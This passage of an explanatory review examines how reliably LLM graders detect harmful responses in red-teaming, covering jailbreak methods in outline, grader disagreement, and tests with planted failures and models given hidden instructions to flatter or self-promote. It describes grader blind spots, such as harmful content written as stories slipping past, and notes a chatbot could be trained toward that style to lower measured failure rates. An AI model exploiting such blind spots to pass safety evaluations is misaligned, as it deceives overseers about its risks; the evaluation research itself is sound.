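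| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 3% |

The two Qwen models had the highest precision but missed most of the failures. A tester who checked only the responses they flagged would find few mistakes and might trust a failure rate of 3% or 8%.

Gao didn't tune the instructions, so better wording might have raised the sensitivity of the three general-purpose models. They are also far smaller than the models most developers would use as graders.

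Dev and colleagues make the best case for larger models. In their RAND study, they used what appear to be the same 596 responses, but gave each a reference score from 0 to 3, the number of people who had labelled it harmful. They tested five commercial models with four kinds of instructions:

- a single rubric in HarmBench's original wording
- a set of weighted subcriteria that an LLM had derived from the rubric
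- a longer rubric that an LLM had rewritten
- a prompt that software had optimised on synthetic examples.

The table shows the average error as a fraction of the scale.

| Grader | Single rubric | Subcriteria | Rewritten rubric | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.436 | 0.469 |
| GPT-4o | 0.105 | 0.196 | 0.524 | 0.138 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.114 | 0.218 | 0.436 | 0.116 |
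| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.133 | 0.387 | 0.437 | 0.153 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.146 | 0.251 | 0.437 | 0.149 |

With the single rubric, every other model had a much lower error than Prometheus 1 (0.346), an open model trained specifically for grading. Dev and colleagues attribute its poor result mainly to the older, weaker model it was built on.

With the rewritten rubric, four models each had an error of 0.436 or 0.437. A grader that scored every response 0 would have an error of about 0.45, because about 45% of the responses were harmful. The longer rubric may therefore have led these models to pass nearly everything. Testers who lengthen a rubric should check that the scores still vary.

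An error of 0.098 is good, but it doesn't show how many failures the grader misses. Across 596 responses, the total error is equivalent to scoring about 58 responses at the wrong end of the scale. GPT-4.1 would have missed about a fifth of the failures if all 58 were harmful responses scored as harmless, and none if they were all false alarms.

### The same kind of grader under attack

The researchers behind *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested graders on responses to jailbreaks. They drew 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and put them to four open models, from Google's Gemma 3 1B to Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B. They prompted the models in five ways:

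- sending the plain request repeatedly
- adding a string of text that a program had optimised to draw compliance
- optimising that string with feedback from a grader
- sampling responses to many randomly altered versions of the request
- having another model rewrite the request.

A version of the StrongREJECT grader then scored every response from 0 to 1, and people labelled only those that scored above 0.5. They rated compliance from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful. An answer could count as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work.

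The researchers compared these labels with verdicts from four other graders: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. They selected 2,746 responses for the main comparison, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of model and attack. On this set, a grader that guesses or flags everything is right 50% of the time, and J is twice the accuracy minus one.

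The HarmBench classifier graded 90% of Gao's responses correctly, but only 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of the larger Gemma's. Across all models and attacks, three of the graders had accuracies of 51%, 54% and 59%, which correspond to J values of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.18. The hypothetical grader in category C had a J of 0.10.

Changing the threshold would not have helped much. On Llama 3.1 8B's responses, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 for the attack with grader feedback to 0.64 for the same kind of attack without it. Each combination of model and attack had an average of about 137 balanced responses, so an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of roughly 0.05. The 0.48 is therefore indistinguishable from random guessing, although the researchers describe it as worse. The 0.64 is probably better than guessing, but still poor.

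Accuracy also differed between harm categories, which included chemical and biological weapons, cybercrime, harassment and misinformation. The researchers show these differences only in a chart, averaged over graders, attacks and models. They warn that evaluations may be biased towards the harms that are easiest for graders to classify. But the audit's 100 requests cover six categories, an average of about 17 each, and accuracy varied greatly between requests, so a few unusual ones could make a whole category look hard to grade. A tester can't assume that this audit's ranking of categories holds for her own grader.

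The preprint of *A Coin Flip for Safety* contains several inconsistent numbers, including the number of labels, which it gives as both 6,642 and 6,442. The first is almost certainly right, because the researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired people to label another 4,272, for a total of 6,642. The ICML 2026 conference abstract also gives 6,642.

The preprint also reports 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but those percentages are swapped. The number of responses falls as the harm rating rises, which supports the counts. So about 22% of the responses that StrongREJECT flagged were harmful, and 78% were false alarms. The preprint is wrong to call this split "relatively balanced".

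### Does the coin-flip result hold more generally?

The audit's result applies to responses that had already misled one grader or were harmful. Most responses in a red-teaming run are instead refusals or irrelevant text, which almost any grader will correctly pass.

A made-up example shows how much this selection can matter. Suppose an attack produces 10,000 responses, of which 300 are harmful, 1,000 are harmless but look harmful, and 8,700 are plain refusals. A first grader flags the first two groups, so people label those 1,300 responses. A second grader flags 90% of the harmful responses, 80% of the harmless ones that look harmful, and none of the refusals.

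| Measure for the second grader | All 10,000 responses | The 1,300 labelled responses |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| J | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy on a balanced set | 91% | 55% |
| Precision | 25% | 25% |

The second grader looks accurate on the full set but is barely better than chance on the labelled one, so the audit doesn't show that safety graders are right only half the time in ordinary use. But its precision is the same on both sets, and three quarters of its flags are false alarms. That is a serious problem for a tester who uses those flags to report an attack success rate, however well the grader handles refusals.

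Mistakes by the human labellers can't explain the poor results. The researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with them in 95% of cases on whether the response was harmful. If 5% of all labels were wrong at random, a perfect grader would still match about 90% of the labels in the balanced set. Different definitions of harm may matter more. The labellers counted a response as harmful if it partly complied but included warnings, or if it gave dangerous-sounding instructions that would fail. A grader with a narrower definition would disagree with these labels even if it interpreted the responses correctly.

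The audit provides much less evidence about missed failures. It can show when one of the four graders passed a harmful response that StrongREJECT had flagged, but nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT passed. The researchers explain that the vast majority of attempts fail, so labelling passed responses would have used up the budget on obvious refusals.

That is a reasonable choice for measuring false alarms, but even a tiny share of missed failures could be a large number. The attack that alters prompts at random made up to 10,000 attempts per request, which allows up to 4 million responses across 100 requests and four models. If one in 1,000 were harmful and missed, up to 4,000 failures would be undetected, compared with the 1,437 that people confirmed.

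A tester can avoid reading thousands of refusals by first removing responses that contain only a short refusal. She should then have people label a random sample of the remaining responses that the grader passed, along with some of the removed ones in case the filter discarded real failures.

### How repeated sampling collects false alarms

An attack counts as successful on a request if the grader flags even one attempt, so false alarms can account for more of the measured success of attacks that make more attempts. Researchers can partly correct for this by multiplying an attack's success rate by the grader's precision for that attack.

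Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. One hypothetical attack draws a single response per request, and 30% of its responses are bad. Another draws 100 responses per request, and 0.1% of them are bad. All responses are independent.

| | One response per request | 100 responses per request |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with at least one flag | 30.5% | 99.5% |
| Precision of a flag | 89% | 1.8% |
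| Success rate multiplied by precision | 27% | 1.8% |
| Requests with at least one bad response | 30% | 9.5% |

The second attack has a far higher raw success rate than the first. Correcting the rates puts the first attack ahead, which is the right order, but makes the second look weaker than it is. Multiplying by precision gives the chance that one flagged response is bad, and the second attack produces about five flagged responses per request. A reader who checked all of them would find at least one bad response for 8.6% of requests.

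*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a real reversal of this kind. In the comparison the researchers highlight, the attack that samples randomly altered prompts had the highest raw success rate and the lowest corrected rate. They conclude that this attack mostly exploited the grader's false alarms. A developer who ranked attacks by raw success rate would have spent the most effort defending against the attack that worked least often.

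The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged response independently has a 22% chance of being harmful, the overall rate in the audit, the chance that at least one is harmful rises to 70% with five flagged responses and 91% with ten. But false alarms on the same request are probably similar to one another, so ten flagged responses may provide little more evidence than one.

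Several flags also aren't enough to show that a model fails on a request. If the grader's false-alarm rate were 1%, a model that never fails would still produce about 100 flagged responses in 10,000 attempts. People need to read the flagged responses, or the tester needs to compare the number of flags with the number expected from false alarms alone.

More optimisation didn't reliably produce more harmful responses either. In the labelled data, human ratings of harm stayed roughly level as the attacks progressed. But even early in the attacks, people labelled only flagged responses. The researchers acknowledge that this probably removed many refusals and raised the level of harm at the start.

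The precision correction has a more basic limit, which is that it can only lower a rate. Gao recommends it for graders that flag too much. For the HarmBench classifier, it changes the measured rate of 53% to 44%, close to the true 45%. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it changes 8.4% to 7.9%, even further from the truth. The full relationship also includes missed failures:

true rate = measured rate × precision / sensitivity

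For Qwen 2.5 7B, that gives 0.084 × 0.94 / 0.174, or about 45%. The formula requires a sensitivity estimate, which a tester can't calculate if she labels only flagged responses. Precision also depends on how often the model fails, so she can't reuse a figure from another model or attack. In Gao's data, 84% of the HarmBench classifier's flags were correct, but if the true failure rate were 2%, only about 11% would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

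### Why agreement among graders is weak evidence

A tester without human labels might use several graders and trust the verdicts on which they agree. The researchers behind *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested this idea with a *concordance score*:

concordance = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of graders that flag a response, and a term with a zero share counts as zero. The score is 1 if all four graders agree, 0.19 if they split three to one, and 0 if they split evenly.

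The researchers averaged this score over the responses to each request and compared it with the graders' average accuracy. High agreement did not reliably mean high accuracy. On several requests, the graders agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. The graders' average scores didn't clearly correlate with human ratings either.

The likely cause is that graders make the same mistakes. To study these mistakes, the researchers built *JudgeStressTest*, a set of 971 responses on which at most one of the four graders was right. If these came from the 2,746 balanced responses, they make up about 35% of that set. If four graders were each right 55% of the time and their errors were independent, at most one would be right on only about 24% of responses.

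The researchers then checked whether responses that were hard for three of the graders were also hard for the fourth. Three of the graders had overall accuracies of 51% to 59%, but each was right on only 17% to 30% of the responses that the other graders all got wrong. When one of the other three was right, the fourth grader's accuracy was 34% to 45%.

The four graders could share these errors simply because they flag almost every non-refusal. They would then agree on nearly every response in the audit, but on a balanced set they would be right about only the harmful half. Selecting responses with StrongREJECT also removed the refusals that the graders would all have labelled correctly. Agreement is probably a better guide in an ordinary run, but mostly for the easy responses that worried the tester least.

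When two graders give opposite verdicts on a response, one of them must be wrong under a given definition of harm, so these responses are good ones for humans to label. The tester still needs to label some responses on which the graders agree, because comparing verdicts doesn't reveal errors the graders share.

### The case for keeping only the gradable requests

As a remedy, the researchers propose *ReliableBench*, which consists of the 41 requests, out of 100, on which the graders were most accurate. They ranked the requests by average accuracy and added them one at a time, starting with the highest. Average accuracy was 70% on the 41 requests. On all 100, it was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a chart caption.

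They argue that a comparison between two attacks is worthless if its result depends mainly on the grader's mistakes, and that a smaller set of requests with clearer verdicts would make the comparison more trustworthy. They found that accuracy fell steadily as they added harder requests, with broadly similar results across models and attacks.

The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because the researchers chose the 41 requests using the same labels they used to measure the 70%. Some requests will have ranked highly by luck. The balanced set has an average of 27 responses per request. If every request were equally hard and had that many responses, selecting the best 41 would still raise the measured average by about five to nine points, depending on how strongly the graders' errors were correlated. New labels for the 41 requests would show how much of the gain is real.

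Accuracy may also be the wrong basis for selecting requests. The researchers describe balancing harmful and harmless responses within each combination of model and attack, but not within each request. A grader that flags everything will be accurate on a request if nearly all the flagged responses to it are harmful, and inaccurate if nearly all are harmless. Some of the 41 requests may therefore have entered the set because the models often failed on them, even if the graders could not tell good responses from bad ones.

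Even if the 70% is right, it corresponds to a J of only 0.40 on a balanced set. If each request counts equally, the 59 discarded requests must have averaged about 48% or 41% accuracy, depending on which overall average is correct.

For a tester looking for failures, the main objection is that the grader's verdict provides the least information about the model on those 59 requests. In the earlier example with three categories, dropping C would leave a true failure rate of 11% and a measured rate of 14.4%. The evaluation would look more accurate, but the results would omit the 20% failure rate in C. A developer who trained against such a benchmark could also make C worse without noticing.

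ReliableBench is best suited to comparing attacks or defences on the same set of requests. A red-teaming programme should keep the discarded requests on a separate list and have people label the responses to them. JudgeStressTest can help in choosing a grader, but a grader will score worse on it than elsewhere, because the researchers selected responses that similar graders got wrong.

### Style and missed failures

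Eiras and colleagues directly measured how often graders miss harmful responses. They took 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses from JailbreakBench, a public collection of jailbreak results, and had an LLM rewrite them as bullet points, as formal news and as stories. A person labelled the new versions without seeing the graders' verdicts and agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had changed the style of the responses without changing whether they were harmful.

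| Grader | Missed, original | Missed, bullet points | Missed, news | Missed, story | J, original | J, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% | 0.86 | 0.82 |

The largest increase, 24 percentage points, was for the HarmBench classifier, which missed 18 of the 50 harmful stories, compared with 6 of the originals. It also raised fewer false alarms on the harmless stories, 7 instead of 11. The failure rate measured with it therefore fell from 55% to 39%, although the true rate stayed at 50%. With only 50 harmful responses, the exact size of the increase is uncertain, but a rise from 6 to 18 is unlikely to be due to chance.

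This matters for red-teaming because some jailbreaks ask for harmful material as part of a story. If the grader misses more failures in that style, the attack will look less effective than it is. A developer could also lower the measured failure rate by training a chatbot to write in a more literary style. However, testers can't assume that every grader misses more harmful responses when they are written as stories. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer, but it flagged more harmless ones.

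Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, studied similar effects in paired comparisons. Their data contained 2,303 pairs of responses, each labelled by three people, in five areas including misinformation, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. They tested 11 LLM graders by pairing a response with a copy that had one superficial change, such as an apology at the start or a made-up source. The right verdict was a tie, since the change had no effect on safety.

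Most graders preferred the copy with the apology. That copy's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 97 percentage points with GPT-4 Turbo as the grader and by 83 points with GPT-4o. Cohere's Command R preferred the copy without the apology by 49 points, while the larger Command R Plus was almost unaffected. Larger models weren't always more robust, though. Llama 3 70B favoured the apology more than Llama 3 8B did.

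A small bias looks large when two responses are nearly identical, because the grader has nothing else to base its choice on. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant therefore also compared responses from two different models, adding apologies to all of one model's responses. This raised GPT-4 Turbo's preference for that model by 15 points, which is much less than 97 but enough to change which of two similar models appears safer.

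The graders in this experiment chose between responses instead of passing or flagging each one, so it doesn't give a miss rate. But it suggests that a grader could miss a failure by treating an apology as a sign of refusal even when a harmful answer follows. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that graders that agreed more with people weren't necessarily less sensitive to such changes. If most safe responses in a labelled set begin with an apology, a grader can reach high agreement with the labels by detecting apologies.

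They also tried panels of several graders. Panels of carefully chosen graders agreed better with people and were less sensitive to superficial changes, though some sensitivity remained. This is more encouraging than the result from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, probably because the graders in the panels had different biases. An apology is less likely to mislead a panel if one grader lowers its score for apologies and another is unaffected by them. Adding more graders with the same bias would not help.

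RAND researchers have since built a tool for running such checks on any grader. The tool, described in *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), generates altered versions of responses from an existing test. Only some of the edits change a response's meaning. The score should change when an edit changes the meaning and stay the same otherwise.

In preliminary experiments, *Judge Reliability Harness* tested four graders on four benchmarks covering safety, persuasion, misuse and the behaviour of AI agents. No grader was reliable in every setting, and changes in formatting, wording or length were enough to cause errors. A grader with a low average error on HarmBench therefore still needs to be checked in each category and on the style of response that each attack produces.

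## Experiments that swap the grader or plant known failures

Human labels are expensive, so the audits that relied on them covered few attacks and harm categories. Two other kinds of experiment need far fewer labels. Researchers can keep a model's responses fixed, change the grader, and see how much the measured failure rate changes. They can also plant known failures and count how many the grader catches.

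### The same responses under two graders

Garak is an open-source vulnerability scanner that sends a model prompts from a library of attacks and reports an attack success rate for each category. Most of its built-in graders are simple rules that search a response for particular words or patterns, and only 18% use a model. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, Fujitsu Research, 2026) ran 25 of Garak's attack categories against Mistral Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. It ran each scan three times at temperature zero, so many of the about 23,000 responses it collected are probably near-duplicates. xAI's Grok 4.1 then graded the same responses with one general rubric.

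Grok and the default graders gave opposite verdicts on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of responses in six of them. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% in the Continuation category to 97% in the Misleading category.

When two graders disagree about a response, exactly one of them is wrong, so their error rates add up to at least the disagreement rate. In Misleading, therefore, at least one of the two graders was wrong on at least 48.5% of responses.

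To find out which grader was wrong, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, judge the responses in the 22 categories without seeing the other verdicts. They instructed it to identify the attack's goal, inspect the response and decide whether the attack had achieved it. With GPT-5.2's verdicts as the reference, the default graders were right 72% of the time on average, while Grok was right 89% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o 85% and Microsoft's Phi-4 82%. A majority vote of the three LLM graders reached 88%, slightly less than Grok alone.

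### What the errors would do to a safety report

The averages conceal very different kinds of error, as four of the categories show.

| Category | Default grader | GPT-4o | Phi-4 | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 2.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% | 93.7% |
| MalwareGen | 20.7% | 96.0% | 86.3% | 95.3% |
| Topic | 51.2% | 62.5% | 58.9% | 59.5% |
| Leak Replay | 88.0% | 60.7% | 57.0% | 79.0% |

A pass/fail grader that is right 2% of the time gives almost exactly the reverse of the reference verdicts, so swapping "pass" and "flag" would make it 98% accurate. In Misleading, the measured failure rate must lie within two points of 100% minus the true rate. If the attack worked on a model 10% of the time, the measured rate would be about 90%, and if it worked 90% of the time, the measured rate would be about 10%. If it worked half the time, the measured rate would be about right even though nearly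 every verdict was wrong.

In MalwareGen, the default grader was wrong on 79% of responses. If a model really produced malicious code in 90% of attempts, the measured rate would be between 11% and 31%, and the category would look fairly safe. If the model did so in 10% of attempts, the measured rate would be between 69% and 89%, and the developer might work for weeks on a minor problem. Erez and colleagues report only overall accuracy for each category, not separate rates for misses and false alarms, so readers can't tell which of these happened, though a developer could probably find out by reading ten responses.

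Switching graders would achieve little in the Topic category, where no grader got above 63%. Erez and colleagues suggest that when every grader does badly, the criterion for a successful attack may be ambiguous, and the scanner's developers may need to refine or remove the attack. Removing it would hide a possible risk, as dropping the hardest requests does in ReliableBench. A tester could instead define what counts as a failure, have people label some responses using that definition, and report the category as unmeasured until a grader can match those labels.

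Leak Replay shows that an LLM is not always the better grader. The default rule matched the reference more often than any of the three LLMs did, and it cost almost nothing to run.

### Replacing graders selectively

Erez and colleagues ranked the default graders by how much accuracy each category would gain from a switch to Grok, then replaced them in that order. The first few replacements raised average accuracy from 72% to 81.9% and added $0.15 to the cost of a scan. The next group raised it to 88.6% for $1.66. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% after 17 replacements. Replacing all 22 cost $5.25 and lowered accuracy to 89.3%, because Grok was worse than the default grader in four categories.

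Most of the benefit came from replacing a few very bad graders. By the published accuracies, the Misleading, MalwareGen and Divergence categories account for about 62% of the overall improvement. Latent Injection's long prompts made up 47% of the text Grok had to read, or roughly $2.50 of the $5.25 cost. The switch raised accuracy in that category from 89.3% to 91.3%, which adds less than a tenth of a point to the average over 22 categories.

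This ranking gives every category the same weight, so a safety tester shouldn't copy it unchanged. Two extra points in a category with severe failures could easily be worth $2.50 to her. Ranking by the gain in J instead of plain accuracy, with more weight for severe harms, would suit her better.

The quoted costs also leave out GPT-5.2's verdicts, which she would need to rank anything. If she has already paid a stronger model to judge every response, she can use its verdicts for that scan, so she saves money only by reusing the ranking on later scans. That works only if the graders make similar errors on the next model's responses.

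Erez and colleagues argue that they do. They draw an error bar around each attack success rate that extends in each direction by the share of Grok's verdicts that GPT-5.2 disputed. For a given attack, the bars have the same width for all three models. But Erez and colleagues appear to have calculated one share per attack for all the models together, which would make the widths match automatically. One grader's J differed greatly between two models in the biology grades discussed earlier, which is a reason to check again.

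### How far to trust the reference model

GPT-5.2 can be wrong too, so the study's first author checked it by labelling 200 randomly chosen responses. The two agreed on 93% of them. GPT-5.2 flagged ten responses that the author passed, and passed four that the author flagged.

That is enough to support the main result. If GPT-5.2 was wrong on 7% of all responses, Grok's true accuracy could be between 82% and 96%, depending on whether the two models made the same mistakes. The default graders' accuracy would be between 65% and 79%, so they would still be less accurate than Grok.

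The check has only about eight labelled responses per category, far too few to assess any single category. Three of GPT-5.2's four missed failures were in Topic, so some of the "errors" in that row of the table may be mistakes by GPT-5.2, the reference model. Four of its ten false alarms were in the Encoding category, where it counted partly decoded text as a full success.

Grok and GPT-5.2 are also similar kinds of grader, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found in its audit that graders tend to fail on the same responses. Shared mistakes would make Grok look more accurate than it is, but would not help a word-matching rule. GPT-5.2 also never graded the three categories with little disagreement. If both graders missed most failures there, the method would have labeled those categories stable.

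### A planted failure and its control

Planting known failures removes the need for a reference model, because the tester already knows which responses are bad. Suppose a harmless response to one of the fraud prompts explains how companies detect fake invoices. The tester makes two copies. She adds a sentence on getting a fake invoice past those checks to the first, and a sentence of the same length on reporting fraud to the second. The grader should flag only the first copy. If it flags both, it may be reacting to the extra length or flagging everything on the subject. She can find out which by grading the original as well.

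Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, measures the result with *paired discrimination*:

paired discrimination = (pairs where the grader flags only the faulty version − pairs where it flags only the original) / all pairs

This equals the flag rate among faulty versions minus the flag rate among originals, which is Youden's J for the planted pairs.

Ghafouri started with correct runs by AI agents that look up patient records and order drugs and tests, then made 416 faulty versions, each with one error, such as a wrong patient or a dose ten times too high. Six open models graded the runs. When they saw only the task and the agent's final answer, they flagged between 54% and 56% of the correct runs, depending on their instructions. They flagged faulty runs with an unchanged final answer about as often, so their paired discrimination was −0.01. Without grading the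 correct runs as a control, a tester would have credited these models with catching more than half of the faults.

The cause was that the graders weren't given the agent's actions or the data that came back from the patient records. In 38 of the faulty runs, Ghafouri had deleted a laboratory check that should come before an order. This left the final answer the same, so the graders had no way to detect the fault. When they also received the actions and data, paired discrimination for faults with an unchanged answer rose to 0.81 and false alarms fell to 7%. Adding the agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it lowered detection of misreported clinical values by 0.18, perhaps because the reasoning made the wrong value seem plausible.

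Edits that should change the verdict test whether a grader catches planted failures, and edits that shouldn't change it test whether the grader is stable. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proves that how well a grader does on one test puts no limit on how well or badly it does on the other. For example, a grader that passes everything is perfectly stable under harmless edits but misses every planted failure, while one that flags any edited text catches every planted failure but also flags every harmless edit.

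Detection can also differ sharply between kinds of failure. *EngTrace* (2025), a test of engineering reasoning, planted one defect in each of 120 clean solutions. Half were one-digit slips, and half were conceptual defects that misstated a rule or formula without changing any number. Each of four LLM graders judged the altered step and, separately, the original. They labelled at most about a third of the conceptual defects as errors, and raised no false alarms on the original steps. Such a grader's flags are trustworthy, but a low flag rate would be weak evidence that a model rarely gets concepts wrong.

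### Flipped labels in safety tests

The Judge Reliability Harness, RAND's tool for altering responses from existing tests, applies the same idea to safety graders. In its *label flip* test, one model rewrites a response to reverse the correct verdict while keeping the topic and overall structure. A second model checks the rewrite, and a person can accept, edit or reject it. Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as graders. The table shows the average share of correct verdicts on responses from HarmBench and from FORTRESS, a test of misuse that threatens national security or public safety.

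| Change to the response | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict reversed | 63% | 50% |
| Layout changed (three versions) | 50% to 62% | 73% to 83% |
| Reworded | 72% | 58% |
| Lengthened | 77% | 65% |
| No change, graded repeatedly | 68% | 83% |

On FORTRESS, the graders handled layout changes fairly well but judged only half of the flipped responses correctly. Testing only for stability would have missed this more serious weakness.

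Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting changes generally lowered graders' accuracy more than changes in meaning did, with FORTRESS as an exception. The HarmBench figures are weaker evidence for this than they look. Accuracy appears to mean matching the expected verdict, which the graders did on only 68% of unchanged responses. Some of the errors that seem to come from formatting were therefore probably there already, and the formatting changes themselves may have lowered accuracy by 6 to 18 points.

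Each test also used only roughly 10 to 16 responses, so if a grader's accuracy is 50%, the standard error is at least 12 points. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest average on both HarmBench and FORTRESS and cost a fraction as much as the other graders. That is a good reason to try a cheap grader, but not to assume Maverick will score highest again.

For AgentHarm, which gives AI agents harmful multi-step tasks, the researchers edited 16 transcripts to violate the scoring rubric and 16 to satisfy it. They replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.5 as the grader because Sonnet's written reasoning often contradicted its score. Opus missed 5 of the 16 violations and raised 1 false alarm, while Gemini missed 2 and raised 4. Both graded 26 of the 32 transcripts correctly, but Opus would have reported 12 violations and Gemini 18, when there were actually 16.

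Writing the transcripts with violations was harder than writing the acceptable ones. People had to change at least one message in 14 of the 16 transcripts with violations, but in only 2 of the acceptable ones. Dev and colleagues mainly attribute this to the safety training of GPT-4o, the model that did the editing. Testers who plant failures in dangerous categories will often have this problem, because the models that write most fluently may refuse to write the responses they need.

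### Faults inserted into working programs

Code allows a more precise comparison, because hidden tests can decide whether a real program works. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation*, Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026) collected 517 submissions to a programming contest that allowed AI use. Four LLM graders estimated the chance that the contest system had accepted each program.

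Amin and colleagues then took 134 accepted programs and made 348 copies with a single fault each: a number type too small for large values, a boundary shifted by one, a loop that stopped one step early, or a plus sign changed to a minus. They made another 207 copies with a harmless edit, such as an added comment. They counted it as a reaction if the estimated chance of acceptance fell by more than 0.05.

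| Grader | AUROC, real submissions | AUROC, faulty against harmless edits | Reacted to fault | Reacted to harmless edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.90 | 0.85 | 76% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 78% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.75 | 56% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 69% | 1% |

Claude was the worst of the four at ranking real submissions. But if we treat a reaction as a flag, Claude had the highest J in the table on the planted faults, at 0.68, just above GPT-5.2's 0.67. DeepSeek, which was far ahead on real submissions, had a J of 0.61. Amin and colleagues conclude that ranking real work and detecting an inserted fault are separate abilities.

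Part of the gap comes from the design of the planted-fault test. It measured how much the grader's score changed from the score it gave the original program, and it included only originals that the grader had rated at least 50% likely to be accepted. GPT-5.2 rated 75 of the 134 correct programs below that, so its results exclude them. A grader can therefore do well on this test even if it wrongly rejects many correct programs. A red-teaming run has no clean original to compare with, so a tester needs to know how accurately the grader judges individual responses without one.

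Also, none of the four planted faults was meant to make a program slow, although 147 of the 359 submissions that the contest system rejected ran too slowly. A grader that was bad at recognising slow programs could therefore do well on the planted set and badly on the real submissions.

The graders' estimates also fell less when the faults were subtler. Changing a plus to a minus lowered the average estimate by between 0.67 and 0.87, depending on the grader. Using a number type that was too small lowered it by 0.40 to 0.45 for three graders and by only 0.22 for Gemini. A tester can therefore raise or lower a grader's apparent sensitivity by changing the mix of faults. Nobody ran the altered programs through the contest's hidden tests, and some of the faults may have had no effect, so the true detection rates may be somewhat higher.

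The information given to the graders mattered as much as the choice of grader. In an earlier version of the study, the graders received only an identifier for each problem. Giving them the full problem statement and relevant notes from the participants raised the AUROC on real submissions by between 0.13 and 0.30. With this material, Gemini's AUROC was 0.77 overall but 0.06 on one of the 13 problems, where it ranked the programs almost backwards. A score that low could occur by chance if the problem had very few accepted programs, but either way it would not be visible in the pooled result.

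### Planting a behaviour in the model

Researchers can make the model itself misbehave instead of editing its responses. Anthropic's Bloom tool generates scenarios to draw out a chosen behaviour, simulates the user and has a grader score the transcript from 1 to 10. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) tested the tool on ten versions of Claude, each with hidden instructions to show one odd behaviour, such as flattery or defending the moral worth of objects. They generated 50 conversations with each instructed version and 50 with the same model without the instructions, and repeated this three times. They counted a score of 7 or more as showing the behaviour.

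Such scores were clearly more common with the hidden instructions for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one, so there was no difference for the grader to detect.

They also labelled 40 transcripts by hand. Scores from Claude Opus 4.1, the best grader they tried, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, compared with 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models had an advantage because the researchers had refined the grading instructions in response to these models' mistakes. In a separate test with five gradings per transcript, Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5's scores varied considerably.

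Nine out of ten is a good result for Bloom as a whole but weaker evidence about the grader, because separation also depends on the model that plays the user. For a behaviour in which the target grows more and more enthusiastic, the average gap with the same grader was about six points with most models in that role but only one point with GPT-5. A missing gap can therefore mean that the test never provoked the behaviour.

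A grader that misses most failures can also produce a clear gap between averages. Suppose an instructed model misbehaved in all 50 conversations and the grader flagged 20, while a normal model never misbehaved and the grader flagged 2. The two models would be easy to tell apart, but the grader would have missed 60% of the failures. The test was also easier than a real search, because Gupta and colleagues instructed the misbehaving models with the same description of the behaviour that they gave Bloom. The grader couldn't see the hidden instructions, but it was looking for exactly the behaviour they described.

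### Do planted failures resemble real ones?

Some evidence suggests that artificial failures can stand in for human labels. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) had a model make good texts worse by controlled amounts, then used those texts to check automatic measures of text quality. For question answering, the results correlated above 0.9 with those of a check that used human judgements. The correlation was lower for Hausa, Zulu and Xhosa, which the model wrote less well. The tester also has to choose which errors to plant, so the method can't reveal weaknesses to failures she hasn't thought of.

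Planted failures can look real individually and still be unrealistic as a group. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), people judged faulty programs written by students and by LLMs. They mistook 84% of the LLM programs for human work and rated the errors in them as more plausible than the students' errors. But 68% of the LLM programs had one of two kinds of fault, a wrong condition or a wrong boundary. In 28% of the students' programs, the errors fitted no single named type, for instance because the whole approach was wrong or several slips occurred together. Real failures in AI responses may also not fit a single type, although the study didn't test that.

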